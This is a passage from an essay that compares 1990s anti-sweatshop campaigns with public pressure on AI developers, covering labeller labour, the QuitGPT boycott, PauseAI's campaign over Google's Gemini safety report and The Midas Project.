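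Like garment workers, these workers suffer the harm, know about it first-hand and can, at least in principle, make claims over it. Kenyan workers have petitioned parliament, gone to court and formed their own associations. They have also met responses familiar from the garment industry. In 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. An online platform can leave a country by closing its workers' accounts, whereas a clothing brand has to find new factories. The platform's workers may never have met each other, and they have no shared place, such as a factory canteen, where they could start a boycott.

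The problem also occurs in rich countries. In 2025 more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs with GlobalLogic, a contractor, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some alleged retaliation. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against its code of conduct.

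A large AI developer can have both an AI safety policy for its own models and a supplier code for the contractors who help train them. The apparel record applies almost unchanged to the supplier code, including its lessons about weak control over contractors, pressure on prices, and audits that the buyer arranges. AI safety policies don't cover labellers' pay or mental health, so a company could keep every promise in its safety policy and still run the equivalent of a sweatshop through its contractors.

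Some contract workers may also witness breaches of the safety policy itself. People who rate a model's answers, or try to trick it into giving dangerous ones, may be the first to see that a safeguard doesn't work. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only a developer's own employees, so a contractor who reports the failure could lose the work and have no protection under that law.

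## Does public pressure work on AI developers as it worked on clothing brands?

A contractor who can't safely report a failed safeguard to a regulator can still tell a campaign group. Much of the pressure on clothing brands came from such groups, which embarrassed the brands into writing supplier codes.

In 1996 the National Labor Committee, a small New York group, brought a 15-year-old Honduran garment worker named Wendy Diaz to the United States to confront Kathie Lee Gifford and Wal-Mart. Television viewers saw a girl who worked for a label they already knew, and anyone who disliked the story could buy a different blouse in the next shop. Campaigners also asked for things that people could check. A few months earlier, the same group had pressed Gap over a named factory in El Salvador. Gap had agreed to let local human rights organisations monitor the factory, and it was easy to find out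 whether the monitors had got in.

### Which brands did campaigners choose, and what did it cost them?

The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied 151 large American clothing, textile and shoe companies. Campaigners targeted 40 of them between 1993 and 2000, most in more than one year. In Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014), Bartley said nearly all the large companies could have been credibly accused of benefiting from sweatshops.

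Campaigners tended to choose large companies with a public image to protect. Heavy advertising more than doubled a company's odds of becoming a target, and a good reputation among business people multiplied them by almost two and a half. Tultex, a sportswear maker, bought shirts from a dark, cramped factory in Mexico, much like a nearby one that sewed jeans for Liz Claiborne. Campaigners pursued Liz Claiborne over its suppliers but ignored Tultex, which had spent little on building an image for its brands.

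Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, reports that sales fell 4.7 percent after the campaigns of the 1990s and that stock returns were 1.5 percent lower than expected. Only some types of company lost sales, mainly specialised clothing and shoe brands. According to Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014), good reputations suffered modestly, and the business world's ranking of companies stayed much the same. The 1990s campaigns were unusually prominent. Across 7,729 campaign events against American companies between 2010 and 2015, share prices fell by an average of only 0.1 percent.

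A drop in sales shows that a campaign hurt the company, but it doesn't show whether workers benefited. The best evidence on workers comes from Indonesia, where campaigners targeted factories while the US government pushed for a higher minimum wage. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* found that the two together raised real wages by 50 percent, though the targeted factories were more likely to close. That is a better result than most studies of supplier codes found, but the campaigners were only partly responsible for it.

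### Who can put pressure on an AI developer?

Consumers had their clearest effect in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). OpenAI said its contract contained the same restrictions in a different form, but many users didn't believe it.

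Organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT soon claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) explains that this total included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. Altman admitted that the Pentagon deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic", according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. On 3 March he announced that OpenAI would amend the contract to prohibit surveillance of people in the United States. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads.

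So users with an alternative can influence an AI company within days, but the direct cost to OpenAI was probably small. If all 1.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, it would have lost $360 million a year, less than 2 percent of its annualised revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Common Dreams' *Cancel ChatGPT boycott movement* quotes the organisers' argument that OpenAI was losing market share and spending far more than it earned. A company that depends on new investment has to show growth, so a visible loss of users can matter more than the lost fees.

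The concession also applied to one customer's use of the model, not to OpenAI's safety policy, and the public can't check what happens on a classified network. A boycott would be harder to use against Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, or Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses.

Business customers could become the strongest source of pressure on AI developers, judging by what universities achieved in apparel. College-licensed clothing made up only about 2 percent of the industry, but a university could end a licence with one decision, and its students could occupy the president's office to demand that it do so. The American Prospect's *Campus Anti-Sweatshop Movement* (2001) describes thousands of students taking part in one academic year. A bank or a hospital group could similarly refuse to buy a model until the developer published its safety tests. So far, no major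 customer is publicly known to have won a safety commitment this way.

Universities threatened clothing brands that broke their codes. The Pentagon, the largest institutional buyer of AI, has instead pressed developers to loosen their limits. In January 2026 it gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it punished Anthropic for keeping to its limits.

Google's researchers tried to resist similar terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner, a former research scientist there, says he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. In April, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive to reject classified AI work. Google still signed a contract, which provides that the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for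 autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto.

Staff had done better in 2018, when their protests led Google to drop a military contract. Pentagon officials still remembered this in 2026, and some hesitated to rely on the company. Turner thinks ten researchers who are hard to replace have more leverage than a hundred ordinary engineers, because losing them could wreck a project. That is plausible, but they have to be willing to leave, and he saw no sign that anyone senior had threatened to. He tells only his side and leaves out most of his private conversations, so readers can't check how close he came to succeeding.

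Investors have been the quietest group. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that these disputes could affect, and Google's parent company has many other businesses. If a developer listed on the stock market, campaigners could target its share price, but the listing would also bring in shareholders who want faster releases.

### The campaign over Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a safety report. In May 2024 it had promised at a summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks and to explain whether governments or other outsiders had helped to assess them. PauseAI, a protest group that wants a pause in advanced AI development, describes what followed in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A Google manager said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental".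 Fortune reported the apparent breach on 9 April in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). On 16 April Google published a short report that didn't mention outside testing, and on 28 April it added that external testers had taken part but didn't name them.

PauseAI called a protest for the end of June and then recruited politicians. On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had tested. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute. Time magazine found that the institute had no access to the model before its release.

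Google did better in November with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that month, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the safety results came out with the model this time. He was disappointed that Google still hadn't named the outside testers, but in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among them. The AI Security Institute had access to the model before release, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, in which the group's organiser suggests that the letter helped.

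Public pressure may have worked on Google. The demands were specific, the politicians were prominent, and Google then did much of what they had asked. PauseAI UK costs only about £100,000 a year to run, so its campaign would have been good value even if it contributed only modestly. But California had passed SB 53 in September, and Google had signed the European code, so it also had legal reasons to publish on time. Despite the improvement, critics asked about missing evaluations again in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think.

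The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, has a more mixed record. It began in June 2024 with a campaign against Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about safety and asked it to publish a policy based on evaluations. Eighteen months later, Cognition still wasn't on METR's list of companies with such policies. Few people outside the software business had heard of Cognition, so, like Tultex, it had little public image to protect.

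The Midas Project later rated every company that had signed the Seoul commitments on whether it had published the promised policy. It found that many fell short, as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes. By METR's count, twenty companies had signed by December 2025. OpenAI and xAI both gave public explanations in response to The Midas Project's complaints against them, but neither company withdrew the model in question.

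### Are corporate campaigns a good model for AI safety?

Jamie Harris, who has studied the history of social movements, argued in 2023 that AI safety groups should copy animal welfare campaigners, who had won about 3,000 new company policies in a decade. Of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2022, 88 percent had done so. Harris thought AI had plenty of policy experts and a few protesters, but lacked professional organisations that would press particular companies for months, starting with friendly meetings and going public if those failed.

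The 88 percent figure, which comes from a funder of the campaigns, is a striking exception to the poor record of voluntary promises. The promise itself probably explains much of this, because it is clear whether a hen is in a cage, and the extra cost of the eggs is small and predictable.

A former animal welfare campaigner made this objection in reply to Harris. The campaigner suggested that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. Cage-free eggs add a limited amount to the price of one ingredient, but an AI developer may believe that it would lose the whole market if it fell behind. AI campaigners also didn't yet know exactly what to ask for. If a company agreed to outside audits, someone would still have to decide who did them, what they covered and which models they applied to. Food companies had always readily declared themselves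 "committed to animal welfare" while resisting any standard that an outsider could hold them to.

Harris answered that the fear of falling behind also gives campaigners leverage, because a delay of a few months could hurt a company badly. The campaigner largely accepted this but still wanted an independent body to approve safety tests. Companies could then promise, before the tests existed, to use whatever tests that body approved. Chicken campaigners had similarly persuaded companies to commit to breeds that a certifier would choose once it finished its research.

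The complaint that demands are vague is weaker now than it was in 2023, at least for demands about publication. Those are as easy to check as a demand for cage-free eggs. A demand not to release an unsafe model is still hard to verify and could cost far more to meet. So far, pressure has got AI companies to publish documents and amend a contract, much as clothing brands first fixed problems that were visible and cheap to solve.

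### Do campaigns punish the companies that publish most?

Tyler Johnston, who later founded the Midas Project, raised a different worry in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. One campaign against responsible scaling policies had run advertisements quoting AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe. Johnston thought it was good that these leaders spoke openly and that companies published safety policies, even weak ones. He worried that companies might say less if campaigners used those warnings and policies against them. He preferred the approach of animal welfare groups, which praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for a new commitment even though its suppliers probably still mistreated chickens.

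Some readers disagreed. One argued that the public deserves to know when people build something they think could kill everyone, however this affects the builders' candour. Another said that extreme groups make moderate demands look reasonable, so there could hardly be too much pressure. Johnston replied that this works when the extreme group attacks the industry, but not when it attacks the moderate reform. He said activists who dismissed cage-free eggs as a scam had only made his campaigning harder. The second reader withdrew the objection.

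The apparel evidence partly supports Johnston's fear. Bartley and Child found that a link to social responsibility, such as a charitable foundation or a place in an ethical investment index, didn't by itself make a company more likely to be targeted. But large, heavily advertised, well-regarded companies that were also in the index were among the most likely targets.

Brands that disclosed their factories took a similar risk. Nike published its full list of more than 700 supplier factories in 2005, before most of its rivals. The list made it easier for unions and reporters to connect an abuse to Nike than to a brand that kept its suppliers secret. Campaigners eventually dealt with this by demanding disclosure itself. From 2016 a coalition of unions and human rights groups asked 72 companies to publish the same details about their factories, then reported which had agreed and which had not,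 so a brand could no longer avoid criticism by keeping its suppliers secret.

A developer may stay silent about safety if publishing makes it more likely to face a critical campaign. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a safety report earns a developer $10 million in goodwill but carries a 60 percent chance of a campaign that would cost it $50 million. On average, the developer loses $20 million by publishing. If a silent company has only a 20 percent chance of facing such a campaign, it loses $10 million on average, so silence is the better choice. If campaigners pursue silent companies often enough to raise that chance to 70 percent, the average loss from silence rises to $35 million, and publishing becomes the better choice.

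AI campaigners can ask every developer the same questions by the same date and treat a refusal to answer as a failure. The Midas Project's Seoul ratings worked roughly this way. Campaigners can also combine praise with criticism, as the Future of Life Institute does when it credits Anthropic for its detailed framework and openness but tells it to reverse its 2026 retreat from its promise to pause. They could give a company credit for reporting a problem itself and save their harshest criticism for problems it hid. They would still need to criticise dangerous practices that a company openly admits, or companies could escape criticism just by disclosing them.

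### Does it help that there are so few frontier developers?

Apparel campaigners had to trace clothes through hundreds of thousands of factories. A handful of people can read every safety policy that AI developers publish and compare each new model's documents with its developer's promises. Bartley and Child also found that companies which had faced one campaign were more likely to face another, so a few well-known developers can expect continuous attention.

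The small number of AI developers also has a drawback. An AI developer that gives in to pressure changes the rules only for its own models, whereas a large clothing brand's new rules could reach hundreds of suppliers, some of which also sewed for its competitors. If the concession slows the developer down, customers may move to a rival that has promised less. The developer may then use a clause that lets it loosen its policy in response to rivals' conduct.

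Restraint can sometimes win customers. Anthropic gained users when it refused the Pentagon's terms, though it also lost government business. Those users could see what Anthropic had refused and why it mattered to them. They would have trouble seeing the benefit of an extra month of testing for biological weapons risks, because there would be no identifiable victims. A rival might also release a better model during that month.

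Campaigners can reduce the disadvantage of moving first by making the same demand of every leading developer and letting each promise take effect only when the others have signed. This would be impractical with thousands of factories, but it is feasible with five or six companies. But it gives the least willing company a veto, so campaigners would have to focus most of their pressure on that company, even if it has published little and has no safety reputation to lose.
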